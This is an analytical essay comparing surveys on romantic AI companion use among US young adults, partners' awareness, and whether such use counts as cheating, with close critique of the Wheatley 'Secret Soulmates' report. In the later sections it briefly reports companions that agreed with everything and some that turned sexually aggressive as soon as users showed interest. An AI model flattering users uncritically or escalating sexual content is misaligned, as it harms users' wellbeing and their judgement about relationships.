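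The 19% also seems too high as an estimate for American adults. The researchers recruited an extra 1,000 young adults to study them in more detail. If about a fifth of the other 2,000 people were also young, young adults would make up about 47% of the sample. The rates by sex average about 27% for young adults and 12.5% for older ones, so the overall rate in that sample would be 19.3%, almost exactly the published figure. If young adults made up their true share of about a fifth, the rate would be closer to 15%. Researchers normally use weights to correct for this kind of oversampling, but the match suggests that the survey's researchers did not. The oversampling does not affect the figures for young adults.

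That 27% is best compared with the 49% of partnered young adults in the new survey who gave any answer other than "never". The share could have nearly doubled in so short a time because chatbots were spreading quickly, but the answer scale may also have contributed. Someone who once typed something flirtatious to ChatGPT might say no to a yes-or-no question but choose the second step on a four-step scale, since "never" would not be strictly true.

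According to Dolan's article, Willoughby said in August 2025 that his group had already completed a new national study of young adults with much more detailed questions about AI companions. If this was the *Secret Soulmates* survey, as the description suggests, its fieldwork came before Gallup's. Any growth in companion use between the two surveys would then make the gap between 15% and 10% harder to explain.

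The most widely shared of the high figures came from Vantage Point, a Texas counselling service that treats relationship problems. In its 2025 survey of 1,012 adults, 28% said they had had at least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI. According to The Independent, the study listed 30 platforms on which respondents claimed to have such relationships. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* notes that this was the company's first published research and that it used SurveyMonkey, and advises readers to treat it as an informal poll.

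Vantage Point's use of SurveyMonkey matters little, since a survey run on it can still have a good sample. Gizmodo makes a better argument by comparing Vantage Point's figure with a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, in which 16% had interacted with AI as a romantic companion. Relationships should be rarer than interactions, yet Vantage Point's figure for relationships was nearly twice as high. Vantage Point also published no breakdown by age, so it is unclear whether its sample was unusually young.

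In two of its comparisons, Gizmodo misstates which group the figure describes. It gives Match's 16% as a share of adults, but Particle.news' *AI Chatbots Solidify Roles as Romantic Partners and Teen Confidants* says that Match surveyed American singles. It also reports the Institute for Family Studies' result as 1% of young Americans, but the institute was describing only those who were neither married nor living with a partner. Match's figure for Generation Z respondents was 33%, not far from the Brigham Young group's 27% for young adults. Both surveys suggest that a quarter to a third of young adults had at least tried a romantic chat by 2025, though neither can show how many did so more than once.

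### Companionship in random samples

The newest results from probability samples, which have far fewer bogus respondents, cover companionship in general, not romance specifically. They are still a useful check, because someone with an AI boyfriend is probably using a chatbot for companionship.

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that only 7% of adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship, which included friendship as well as romance. That is a share of all adults that age, whether or not they use chatbots. As a share of young chatbot users it would be nearly 11%, so a change of base could easily produce something like Gallup's 10%. Many more, 20%, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. If the Wheatley respondents had counted confiding in ChatGPT as chatting with a companion, a figure of 15% would not be surprising.

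An earlier random sample gave a much higher result than Pew's 7%. AP-NORC is a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) surveyed 1,437 adults in July 2025 and found that 16% had ever used AI for companionship. *40% of US adults have used AI for work tasks*, an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar, gives about a quarter for those under 30. Only 386 people were in that age group, but the margin of error, around six points either way, is too small to account for the difference from Pew's result.

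It is also unlikely that three quarters of young companion users stopped in the seven months between the polls, when overall chatbot use was growing. The wording of the questions is a better explanation. AP-NORC asked whether people had ever used AI for companionship, so a single use counted. Pew asked whether they "ever use" a chatbot for it, and because that is in the present tense, people may leave out something they tried once. AP-NORC also asked about AI of every kind, and some people may have thought of a voice assistant. Even good random samples can produce figures that differ by a factor of three or four if the questions differ.

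Romantic use could also exceed Pew's 7%. A man who uses a chatbot for sexual role-play may think of it as entertainment, an answer that 33% of adults under 30 gave, rather than companionship. People can also become attached to a chatbot they use mainly for something else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an academic paper unconnected with the Elon poll, asked chatbot users to give their main purpose and to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Among those who did not choose companionship as their main purpose, 46.8% used words such as "friend" or "companion". Of all participants, 11.8% used romantic terms. They were all chatbot users, so that figure cannot be applied to young adults in general, but it does suggest that a question about purpose misses some attachments.

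Two polls by the company Verasight show how much a question's wording can change the result. Verasight recruits its panel partly at random, by post and text message, and partly through online advertising. *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that 6% of 1,000 adults polled in November 2025 said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of another 1,000 adults, polled in May 2026, said they had ever used "AI companion apps", and 8% called themselves frequent users.

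It seems unlikely that a third of American adults have used something like Replika. In Pew's survey only 3% used Character.ai, a popular service for chatting with fictional characters, and in the British survey no more than 5% had used AI designed for companionship. Many of Verasight's respondents presumably took "AI companion" to mean any helpful chatbot. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), which draws on the same May survey, found that 88% were not at all likely to consider one. The Wheatley question specified a romantic partner, but respondents who stopped reading at the word "companion" could have made the same mistake.

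### Why a share of conversations is not a share of people

AI companies can study companionship without a survey by sorting the conversations in their logs by topic. This avoids false answers and faulty memories, but it gives a share of conversations or messages, and there is no fixed way to convert that into a share of people.

Suppose 1,000 users have 20,000 conversations in a month, of which 200, or 1%, are romantic. Those 200 could come from 50 users with four each, which is 5% of users, or from five users with 40 each, which is 0.5%. Romantic conversations would make up 1% of the logs in both cases. To find the share of people, the researchers would have to count accounts instead, and even then they would count someone with two accounts twice.

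The share of conversations that are romantic will often be lower than the share of people who have them, because someone with an AI girlfriend may also use the same chatbot all day for recipes and spreadsheets. Depending on how the company defines a conversation, a romantic exchange that lasts for weeks and contains thousands of messages may count only once. A company's logs also leave out what its users do on other services, and they do not normally record whether a user is married. A tiny romantic share in a general chatbot's logs is therefore compatible with a survey figure several times as high.

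Forum posts are similarly hard to compare with the survey's figure. In the Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 4.1% of the 1,506 posts (about 62) came from people whose human partner knew about the AI, and 0.7% (about 11) described an AI relationship kept secret from a partner. One member could have written several of these posts. A further 72.1% came from people who were single or did not mention a partner.

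### The range for young adults

The table puts the surveys side by side. The last column gives the share of all young adults wherever the published figures allow it.

| Survey | Sample | Fieldwork | What people reported | Published result | Young adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willoughby and colleagues | 2,431 partnered adults aged 18–30; opt-in | Undated, perhaps by August 2025 | "Often" chatted with a romantic companion | 15% | 15%, partnered only |
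| Gallup | 2,473 adults aged 18–28; nationally representative | October 2025 | Chatbot as girlfriend or boyfriend, past month | 10% | 7.4% or 10% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 adults online, 1,000 of them companion users; opt-in, weighted | May 2026 | "Romantic chat", past six months | 9% of companion users | About 3.6% |
| Wheatley Institute | 2,969 adults; online, with quotas | Published February 2025 | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% | About 27% |
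| Match | Singles | 2025 | Ever engaged with AI as a romantic companion | 16% | 33% of Generation Z singles |
| Vantage Point | 1,012 adults; SurveyMonkey | 2025 | Ever had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI | 28% | – |
| AP-NORC | 1,437 adults; probability | July 2025 | Ever used AI for companionship | 16% | About 25% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults; probability | February 2026 | "Ever use" chatbots for companionship | 4% | 7% |
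| Verasight | 1,000 adults; partly random | November 2025 | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection | 6% | – |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults; partly random | May 2026 | Ever used "AI companion apps" | 35% | – |

The evidence suggests that roughly 4% to 10% of US young adults have used AI romantically within the past one to six months. Pew's figure of 7% is in the middle of that range, but it comes from the best sample and covers companionship of any kind. The true figure for romantic use is therefore perhaps more likely to be in the lower half of the range, unless many romantic users do not think of what they do as companionship. The share who have ever tried a romantic chat is much higher, probably around a quarter, though this estimate is based mainly on online quota surveys.

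The Wheatley figure is above that range, but it covers only young adults in relationships, and none of the comparison surveys found so far gives a separate rate for that group. The closest evidence is the Brigham Young group's 2025 data. Dolan reports that people in committed relationships in that data were more likely than single people to have used romantic chatbots, but he does not say by how much.

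Assume that half of young adults are in a committed relationship and that 15% of these currently use a romantic companion. Those users would make up 7.5% of all young adults. If Gallup's 10% is right, the rate among single people must be 5%, a third of the rate among those with partners. If Gallup's figure should be 7.4%, almost no single people can be using one, which is hard to reconcile with Match's results. If the Elon figure of 3.6% is right, the rate among partnered young adults cannot be above 7.2%, even if every user has a partner.

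## What users hide from their partners, and whether it is cheating

The Wheatley survey may overstate how many partnered young adults use AI companions, but unlike the other pollsters, Willoughby and colleagues asked regular users how much their human partner knew about the companion. Thirty percent said their partner didn't know about it, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly but not fully aware. These add up to 55%, the figure behind the claim that about half hide it. By subtraction, about 45% had a partner who knew all about it.

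### How many people hide it

According to the report, the people who answered this question often chatted or often role-played with a companion. The 15% in the headline includes only those who often chatted. Since 13% often role-played and 9% did both, the larger group is about 19% of the sample (15 + 13 − 9). The executive summary does not mention the difference, and most readers will apply the 55% to the 15%. The table shows the result for both groups.

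| Partner's awareness | Share of regular users | Share of all respondents, if regular users are 15% | Share of all respondents, if they are 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Somewhat aware | 11% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Mostly aware | 14% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| All three groups | 55% | 8.3% | 10.5% |

So about 4.5% of these young adults were hiding an AI companion from their partner completely, and about 8% were hiding one at least partly. On the wider base, the shares are nearly 6% and a little over 10%. Either way, only about 110 to 140 people said their partner knew nothing. If a third of the apparent users were bogus, as in the earlier hypothetical, a third of these answers would be meaningless.

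"Hide" is also a strong word for the 14% whose partners are "mostly aware" of their AI companion. They have probably told their partners the main thing, and few couples tell each other everything. Without this group, 41% of regular users keep their use largely hidden, while 59% have a partner who mostly or fully knows. The institute's web page nevertheless calls the interactions simply "secret".

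An unpublished Canadian survey of 1,815 adults found more concealment. Nearly two-thirds of the people who used romantic companions had kept it from their partner, according to an article reprinted in News Arena's *Does flirting with an AI companion count as cheating?* (2026). The article does not specify how often someone had to use a companion to count as a user. Some of the difference could come from people who tried one once, lost interest and never thought it worth mentioning.

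Willoughby and colleagues also asked users how much of their use their partner knew about. Among users with a partly aware partner, the average answer was 37%, and only 28% said the partner knew about more than half. These answers are hard to reconcile with the ones in the table, where 56% of the same group called the partner "mostly aware". At least half of those who chose "mostly aware" must have also said that the partner knew about half of their use or less. Perhaps they meant that the partner knew about the AI girlfriend but not about the hours spent with her or the content of the messages.

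### What users think their partner would say

Half of the regular users expected their partner to react positively to learning about the companion, and another 16% expected a neutral reaction. Yet among those who were not fully open, 52% agreed that their partner would disapprove of the full extent of their use, and 34% thought telling their partner would harm the relationship. Willoughby and colleagues see a contradiction between users' confidence and their secrecy.

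The 52% and 34% figures differ mostly because they have different bases. If 52% of the 55% who are not fully open expect disapproval, they are about 29% of all regular users (0.52 × 0.55). That is close to the 34% of all regular users who expected neither a positive nor a neutral reaction. The two figures are consistent if nearly everyone who expects a bad reaction is holding something back, as people generally do about anything awkward, and nearly everyone who has told their partner everything expects a good reaction or has already had one.

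The question about disapproval also differed slightly because it referred to "full use". A wife might accept that her husband chats with an AI girlfriend but object strongly to what he writes in those chats.

The Wheatley report goes further in its conclusion, stating that many young adults are "likely inwardly aware" that full disclosure would harm their relationship. Only a third of those holding something back said it would. By adding "inwardly", the report sets aside the answers of the other two thirds, and it offers no separate evidence for doing so.

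All these figures are respondents' guesses about their partners. The survey reached only one member of each couple, so nobody asked the partners what they knew or how they felt. Some partners may have seen the app on a phone and said nothing. Others may have heard "I talk to ChatGPT a lot" and assumed it was for practical tasks.

Users probably overestimate how favourably their partners view AI companions. Nordmo, Næss and colleagues (2020), in *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, randomly assigned people to read about either a robot that could only have sex or one that could only offer platonic love. Participants tended to wrongly assume that their partner shared their feelings about the robots. The women also viewed robots less favourably than the men did, particularly sex robots. If the same applies to chatbots, a man who enjoys his AI companion will tend to overestimate how well his girlfriend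 would react to learning about it.

Surveys of potential partners also suggest less tolerance than users expect. In the Canadian study, roughly three-quarters of respondents said they would react negatively if their partner used a romantic companion. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that in a survey of about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39, two in five would refuse to date someone who used a companion app. Among women aged 18 to 24, the share was 51%. But some people who strongly object will already have left partners who use companions, and some users will have chosen a partner who shares their interests, so the 50% of users who expect a positive reaction may be less mistaken than the Canadian figure suggests.

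### Privacy and secrecy

Privacy here means not sharing something that a partner has no particular claim to know and would not feel misled about on finding out. Secrecy means withholding something because the partner would mind. News Arena calls the distinction especially important for AI companions, which one partner may regard as private sexual exploration and the other as withdrawal from the relationship. In the Elon University poll reported in *The Rise of AI Companions*, 39% of those who used AI socially or emotionally had told it things they would not tell other people. These could include worries about a lump or a debt, and confiding those to a chatbot would not be considered an affair.

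The 30% of users whose partner was unaware could include both people who deliberately hid their use and people who just hadn't mentioned it. The survey's best evidence of secrecy comes from frequent users who were hiding their use. According to the body of the report, 69% of them said it was "somewhat or extremely important" that their partner not learn the full extent of it. The executive summary applies this figure to "users", which makes it sound as if more than two thirds of all users felt this way.

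If "hiding" includes everyone who was not fully open, the 69% amounts to 38% of regular users (0.69 × 0.55). If it includes only those whose partner knew nothing, the figure is 21% (0.69 × 0.30). That is about 3% to 7% of all partnered respondents, depending on the definition of hiding and on which base is right for regular users. The title *Secret Soulmates* fits this group best, although those who answered "somewhat important" may only want to avoid teasing.

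Only 32% of regular users said that keeping a companion secret from a partner was bad. The question did not separate secrecy from privacy, so many of them may have had privacy in mind. Forty-two percent said that keeping their use secret took little or no effort, and Willoughby and colleagues conclude that people hide it largely because hiding it is easy. But ease does not explain why people want to keep the secret. Willoughby and colleagues also contrast companions with pornography, which may show up in a search history. But a partner who opened a chatbot app would often find the conversations themselves, which are far more revealing than a list of websites.

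### How many people call it cheating

The Wheatley sample was divided on whether using an AI companion is cheating on a partner. About a third said it was, 28% were neutral and 4 in 10 said it was not. On a separate question, 37% agreed that using a companion was acceptable while married and 32% were neutral. These are shares of the whole sample, about half of whom had at least tried chatting with a romantic companion. The authors do not give the answers of regular users separately. (Careless respondents who agree with every statement would have called companion use both acceptable and cheating, so both figures may be slightly too high.)

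Several other organisations have asked about cheating, many of them with a commercial interest in the subject. Talker Research's *Poll* and YouGov's British survey are the polling companies' own work. Mendelson (2025), in *What Infidelity Looks Like In Modern Relationships*, describes a survey of singles by the Kinsey Institute, a sexuality research centre, and the website DatingAdvice.com. Match (2025) also surveyed singles, but its result on cheating is available here only second-hand, from the radio station Alice 96.5's web article *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?* (2025). *Artificial Romance* is a survey by the counselling service Vantage Point, and its high estimate of how common AI relationships are drew criticism. AI Girlfriend Coach (2026), as its name suggests, has a stake in the topic.

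| Survey | Respondents | Behaviour | Call it cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talker Research | 2,000 US adults | Flirting with AI | 24% |
| YouGov | British adults | Romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot | 30% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | 2,431 partnered US adults aged 18–30 | Using an AI companion | About a third |
| Kinsey Institute, in Mendelson | 2,000 US singles | Sexting with an AI companion or chatbot | About a third |
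| Match, in Alice 96.5 | 5,001 US singles | Having an AI boyfriend or girlfriend | 40% |
| Canadian study, in News Arena | 1,815 Canadian adults | A partner's use of a romantic companion | About half |
| AI Girlfriend Coach | 1,709 US adults | A partner's romantic or sexual relationship with an AI | 50.5% |
| Vantage Point | 1,012 US adults | A romantic or intimate AI relationship alongside a human one | 50% to 71%, by age group |

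Much of the variation between surveys follows the wording of the question. Few people think flirting with an AI is cheating, but more think a "relationship" with one is. AI Girlfriend Coach found this pattern within a single survey, in which 33.4% said that any romantic or sexual contact with an AI was cheating and another 17.1% said it became cheating once an attachment formed. The Kinsey survey is an exception. VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners—With AI* reports that 29% of Kinsey's respondents considered a romantic connection with an AI infidelity, slightly fewer than said the same about sexting.

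VICE also reports that 61% "see falling in love or sexting with an AI as cheating". That number appears to be the sum of the two answers, about 32% and 29%, which double-counts anyone who considers both cheating. The share who consider at least one of them cheating could be as low as 32%.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. The Wheatley survey included a neutral option, and more than a quarter chose it. Among those who took a side, about 44% called it cheating (32 ÷ 72), which is much closer to the Canadian result. Vantage Point let people answer that it was cheating but acceptable, and a quarter of those aged 45 to 60 did, which is why that age group has the highest total. YouGov offered a middle answer, neither harmless nor cheating, and 41% chose it for romantic or sexual chats with an AI.

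The Wheatley respondents were lenient for their age. In the Canadian study, members of Generation Z tended to react more negatively than older people, and Vantage Point found that adults under 30 were the most likely to call an AI relationship both cheating and unacceptable. The Wheatley results may be more lenient because the survey offered a neutral option and many of its respondents had tried a companion. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* describes a YouGov poll of nearly 10,000 people in six countries and territories, in which 48% of those aged 18 to 24 thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness through emotional support, while older people were less optimistic. Young people can be hopeful about the technology and still disapprove of its use within a relationship, for instance by thinking that a chatbot is fine for a lonely single person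 but wrong for a husband.

In the Talker Research poll, 36% of Generation Z called getting romantic with AI a dealbreaker, and 27% had had romantic or sexual chats with it. These shares add up to only 63%, so the two groups may not overlap at all, and the poll can't establish the hypocrisy that Fike (2026) raises as a possibility in *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals*. The evidence is stronger in a survey of 1,500 people in India by the affair-dating app Gleeden and the pollster Ipsos. Global Dating Insights' *Survey* reports that 65% considered sexual intimacy with an AI to be cheating and 49% had chosen it over sex with their partner at least once. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have done something they themselves call cheating. An app for extramarital dating is not a neutral sponsor, so the result needs to be replicated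 independently.

### The case for calling it betrayal

People who consider companion use infidelity argue that a couple's promise of exclusivity covers not only sex but also romantic attention, sexual interest and the confidences that partners normally save for each other. On this view, if a man gives all of these to a chatbot every evening, his wife loses them even though the chatbot is not a person. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, lists behaviours that might border on betrayal for some partners, including staying up late to confide in a bot instead of one's partner, sexting with it and hiding the conversations.

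Willoughby told Deseret News that users tell themselves it isn't cheating, but would not want their partner to read a transcript "because it's going to feel and read as if I'm cheating on them". This test is appealing because it makes users consider how their messages would look to their partner. But most people would also hate to have a partner read their diary or their messages to a close friend about the relationship, and neither is an affair. Willoughby would presumably reply that a diary does not read like love letters. That is a fair answer for explicit or romantic chats, but it means the test depends on the content of the messages, and the survey did not collect any messages.

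Some evidence suggests that partners react to a chatbot as a rival. The Canadians felt about as negative about romantic companions as about dating apps and webcamming, both of which involve another person, and more negative than about AI pornography or sex toys. *Examining Relationship Jealousy Towards Artificial Intelligence Using the Response Escalation Paradigm* (2024) asked participants to imagine their partner with either a human or an AI rival in virtual reality, over five stages of increasing threat to the relationship. Jealousy rose across the stages with both kinds of rival, although at the first stage people were more jealous of the human. These situations were imagined, and people do not always predict their own jealousy well. In a real case, a woman on Reddit wrote, "Yes, I know they're not real. No, my feelings did not care," after finding out about her husband's interest in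 AI girlfriend apps.

### The case for calling it fantasy

The opposing view is that infidelity requires another person. A chatbot cannot fall in love with the user, become pregnant, move in or ask him to leave his wife. On this view, role-play with a companion is like erotic novels and pornography, which many couples tolerate and some enjoy together. A partner may dislike it without having been betrayed.

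*'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of human-AI romance, records an online argument about this, prompted by a user who had several AI partners at once. Some commenters called it "emotional infidelity" because dating an AI takes more emotional investment than playing a game. Others pointed out that an AI's replies can be rewritten and that it cannot offer a future. The ability to rewrite replies is a good argument for seeing these relationships as fantasy, since deleting a lover's answer and asking for a better one is close to writing fiction.

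However, a companion, unlike a novel, can ask how a user's job interview went. Users talk to companions as themselves and about their own lives, sometimes including their partner's faults. The comparison with fiction fits someone who plays a pirate captain for an hour much better than someone who tells an AI boyfriend every night what she no longer tells her husband.

The public treats AI as something between fantasy and another person. In the Kinsey survey, about a third of respondents called sexting with an AI cheating. A fifth said the same of watching pornography, 45% of sending money or gifts to a webcam model and, according to VICE, 72% of sexting another human. The British results are similar. In YouGov's *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?*, 15% called having a crush cheating, 40% said so of romantic feelings that one does not act on, and 52% of a deep emotional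 attachment to someone else. The 30% for AI chats is twice the figure for a crush but well below the one for an emotional attachment. Respondents in the Canadian study were harsher, but they were asked about their own partner, which may bring out stronger feelings than a question about couples in general.

### Couples who decide for themselves

Many therapists would let the couple decide whether companion use is cheating. In their view, infidelity means breaking the commitments partners have made to each other, so the same chat can be harmless in one marriage and a betrayal in another. McPherson's *Do AI Chats Count As Cheating?* quotes the therapist Michael Salas, who considers transparency and agreement decisive. The Canadian results partly fit this view, because people in non-monogamous relationships were about half as likely as those in monogamous ones to call companion use infidelity.

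Some couples already use companions openly. *Meet 'AI-Poly,' the Dating Trend* (Fike, 2026) describes relationships between at least one human partner and an AI companion, sometimes with everyone's knowledge. It cites a survey of 1,000 people who identified as "AI-poly", 67% of whom believed that their human relationship had improved since the chatbot arrived. People whose relationship ended over a chatbot are unlikely to adopt the label, so the survey is not good evidence of how such arrangements usually turn out. Fike also describes Ayrin, a married woman who at one point spent dozens of hours a week with a ChatGPT boyfriend called Leo. She eventually lost patience with the chatbot because it agreed with everything, gave it up, and began a relationship with a man she had met through an online community for people with AI companions.

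Most couples have probably never discussed whether using an AI companion is cheating. Mendelson observes that people often assume their partner defines cheating as they do, and with opinion this divided, many of them must be wrong. Couples who haven't discussed it have no agreement to break, but a user who expects the partner to object should still ask first. Otherwise, any new behaviour would be excused until the partner heard of it. By that standard, the 52% of less-than-open users who expect disapproval are in the wrong whether or not anyone calls it cheating, while a user who honestly and reasonably expects indifference is not.

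Partners who know about a companion have not necessarily agreed to it. Willoughby and colleagues report how many partners were aware, but not whether the couples had set any rules. Some of the 45% of users with a fully informed partner may have an arrangement that suits them both, and others may have a partner who found the messages and is still angry.

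## What users say they get from a companion

Willoughby and colleagues asked users about two possible reasons for having an AI companion while in a relationship. Sixty-eight percent said they used companions because they believed this enhanced their real-life relationships, and 54% said they used them to replace specific human relationships. The researchers conclude that many users have unmet needs in their current romantic relationship.

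### Enhancing and replacing relationships

Men gave both reasons more often than women did.

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Companions enhance human relationships: agree | 46.8% | 41.6% |
| Companions enhance human relationships: strongly agree | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| **Total who agree** | **75.6%** | **61.7%** |
| Companions replace specific human relationships: sometimes | 38.9% | 35.3% |
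| Companions replace specific human relationships: often | 21.3% | 13.3% |
| **Total sometimes or often** | **60.2%** | **48.6%** |

Men and women differ by 14 points on whether companions enhance relationships and by 12 on whether they replace them. Willoughby and colleagues nonetheless describe men as only "slightly more likely" to say that companions enhance relationships, and treat replacement as the question on which the sexes really differ. The researchers also suspect that there are two groups of women, because about a third said companions never replaced a relationship, another third said they sometimes did, and only 17.8% chose "rarely", the answer in between. Men's answers also dip at "rarely", though less sharply.

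The 54% combines "sometimes" and "often" answers. Men seem to have been a little under half of respondents, so only about 17% of users said that a companion often replaced a human relationship. The authors describe users only as people who "used AI companions", so they may include people who had only experimented with one.

Since 68% and 54% add up to 122%, at least 22% of users gave both answers. The minimum is 36% among men and 10% among women. The two answers are compatible because "human relationships" can include friends, parents or a therapist as well as the partner. For example, someone who has moved to a new city might talk to a chatbot instead of the friends they left behind, and be better company for their partner as a result.

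*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) includes an interview with a married woman who could plausibly give both answers. Vera, who is 44 and lives in Massachusetts, began using AI for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food, and later fell in love with a customised version of the chatbot Claude. Her husband works a lot, her friends and family live in another country, and she says her alternatives to the chatbot are talking to herself or to the dogs. She may well have unmet needs, but much of what she describes is a shortage of friends.

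A companion can also replace part of what a partner does. A man who complains about his boss to an AI every evening may think he is sparing his girlfriend, who may feel shut out. The survey asked only for his opinion of the effect, so he could truthfully answer that the companion enhances his relationship.

### Two sets of figures

Willoughby and colleagues also asked users to compare the AI with people. The executive summary and the body of the report give different results for all five comparisons.

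| Statement | Executive summary | Body of the report |
|---|---|---|
| It is easier to talk about feelings with the AI than with real people | 68% | 88% |
| They are more open with the AI than with real people | 66% | 88% |
| It is easier to be themselves with the AI | 65% | 88% |
| They wish their partner behaved more like the AI | 50% | 60% |
| They wish conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI | 56% | 68% |

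For the first three statements, the summary and the body both base their percentages on people who regularly chat with a romantic companion, so the figures should match. About 365 people in the sample often chatted with one, so the difference between 68% and 88% is more than 70 people. For the last two statements, the summary refers to "AI romantic companion users" and the body to "frequent AI users", which could be different groups. The report does not mention the discrepancy.

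The summary's figures may cover everyone who had ever used a companion, while the body's figures cover only regular users. If 88% of regular users (15% of the sample) and 59% of those who had only experimented (34% of the sample) found the AI easier to talk to, the combined figure would be 68%. The other pairs of numbers can be reconciled the same way. The summary's description of its first three figures would then be wrong, since it explicitly limits them to people who chat regularly.

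The report's breakdown by sex offers a partial check, because it covers the last two statements for frequent users:

| Frequent users who wish that | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI | 70.6% | 58.5% |
| Their partner behaved like the AI | 63.3% | 52.8% |
| Their partner looked like the AI | 62.1% | 40.3% |

An overall percentage has to lie between the men's and the women's. The summary's 50% and 56% are lower than even the women's figures, so they cannot describe frequent users. The body's 60% for behaviour and 68% for conversation do lie in between, but the rates of use reported for each sex suggest that men are slightly under half of frequent users, which would give about 58% and 64%. For the conversation figure to reach 68%, nearly four in five frequent users would have to be men. The body's figures are therefore the better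 guide, but they may be a few points too high. There is no similar breakdown to check the three figures of 88%.

Press coverage repeated the summary's lower numbers, which Willoughby and colleagues also used in their press release and their article for the Institute for Family Studies. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that about two-thirds found it easier to talk about their feelings or be themselves with a chatbot, and that about half wished their partner behaved more like it. Deseret News printed all five of the summary's percentages as "reasons given for using an AI companion", although respondents were making comparisons, not giving reasons. Willoughby and colleagues' page for the report had no correction notice in July 2026, and no corrected version seems to have appeared since.

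At least half of the users agreed with each statement on either set of figures. In the Wheatley Institute's survey a year earlier, a smaller share of users, 42%, agreed with a similar statement that AI programs were easier to talk to than real people. That survey covered adults of all ages and did not ask specifically about feelings. In the Elon University poll described in *The Rise of AI Companions*, 39% of people who used AI socially or emotionally said it understood them better than most people do. Many of them used it mainly for entertainment, so they were probably less attached than someone with an AI girlfriend.

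### Preferring the AI to a partner

Willoughby and colleagues take the 88% as evidence that users sometimes feel safer with the AI than with their partner. But the three statements compared the AI with "real people" in general, so someone who is shy with colleagues and completely at ease with his wife could agree with all of them. Agreement also need not mean that users prefer the AI, just as few people would conclude that they prefer a diary to a friend because writing in it is easier than confessing something to the friend.

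The wishes about behaviour and conversation are more informative because they refer directly to the partner. However, the report has no figures on how many non-users wish their partner listened better or criticised less. Many probably do, and without their answers readers cannot tell whether users are unusually dissatisfied. Agreeing with any of the statements also meant favouring the AI, so careless respondents who agree with everything would have raised all the percentages.

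Men and women differed most on appearance, with a gap of 22 points, about twice as large as on the other two wishes. Some of this gap may come from how they use companions, since men are more likely than women to generate sexual content often. A user who has generated dozens of pictures of an ideal girlfriend can compare his real girlfriend with them, while someone who only exchanges text with ChatGPT may have no picture in mind. The survey did not ask users whether they had given their companion a face.

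A user's wish that their partner were more like the AI, even if sincere, does not explain why they started using it. They may already have been disappointed in their partner, or they may have become disappointed after months with a companion that never gets tired or changes the subject. A single survey cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, but people can describe the order of events in an interview.

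### How AI romances begin, change and end

Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI when they were between 18 and 25 for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, the most detailed study of young adults so far. They recruited participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and by writing to people who had described their experiences publicly. The interviews lasted a little over an hour on average. Twelve participants then spent up to a week going back through their chats for screenshots of important moments, such as the start of the relationship or a difficult conversation. This "diary" was therefore a record of what they remembered as important rather than a day-by-day account.

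Most of the romances began during a bad period, when participants were lonely at university, on poor terms with their families or worried about exams. Others wanted to try out a fantasy, with partners including a goddess, a celebrity and a professor, and some had seen a video about AI companions on TikTok or YouTube. Participants became more involved because the companion was always available, required very little of them and did not make them feel they were burdening their friends. One woman went from chatting for about two hours to chatting for whole days.

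Thirteen of the 16 users had conflicts with the AI, often when it lost its memory of earlier conversations or behaved differently after an update. Seven broke up with it, and five later went back. Others needed it less after finishing exams or recovering from a breakup. Some missed doing things together, because a chatbot can't watch a film with them, only discuss it.

Most participants thought the relationship had done them good. They said they felt calmer and more confident, and several said they had learned to talk about their feelings. One woman treated her companion as a trial run before college and credited it with helping her make friends. Some participants also told Chen and Hiniker that they now expected more of human partners. Some of these expectations were sensible, such as wanting someone who listens, but one man now hoped for a girlfriend who was "a little more obedient", like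 the one he had created. Another woman felt that constant validation had made her worse at comforting other people.

*(The sample was small and came largely from online communities for enthusiasts, so these effects are participants' own impressions and the numbers do not indicate how common anything is.)*

At least two participants had both a boyfriend and an AI companion at some point. One turned to the AI when her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her, as the Wheatley researchers would expect. The other said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". Both might have told the Wheatley survey that they wished their partner were more like the AI, but the trouble clearly came before the companion only in the first case.

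In a Syracuse University survey described in *Researcher Examines Use of AI in Young Adults' Romantic Lives* (Dwyer, 2026), Rebecca Ortiz and her colleagues questioned 1,500 people aged 18 to 21, about 360 of whom used AI for romantic companionship. About two-thirds of those users had something like a long-term relationship with the AI. Some mentioned loneliness, but quite a few said they used it to practise for relationships with people, a motive the Wheatley report does not discuss. One had rehearsed how to cheer up a partner during a difficult time, and others had worked on flirting. Dwyer gives no percentages for these motives. Ortiz also found that some companions became sexually aggressive almost as soon as a user showed romantic interest, which makes them a poor way to learn about consent.

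### Unmet needs, curiosity, sex or practice

These studies support the idea that people use companions to meet unmet needs, but many of those needs had little to do with a romantic partner. Participants lacked friends, supportive parents or someone to talk to before an exam. Willoughby and colleagues propose that people use companions to get "anything their real-life partner is unwilling or unable to provide". This explanation is so broad that hardly any use could count against it. For example, it covers talking to a goddess character or getting replies at four in the morning every night, because no human partner could provide either.

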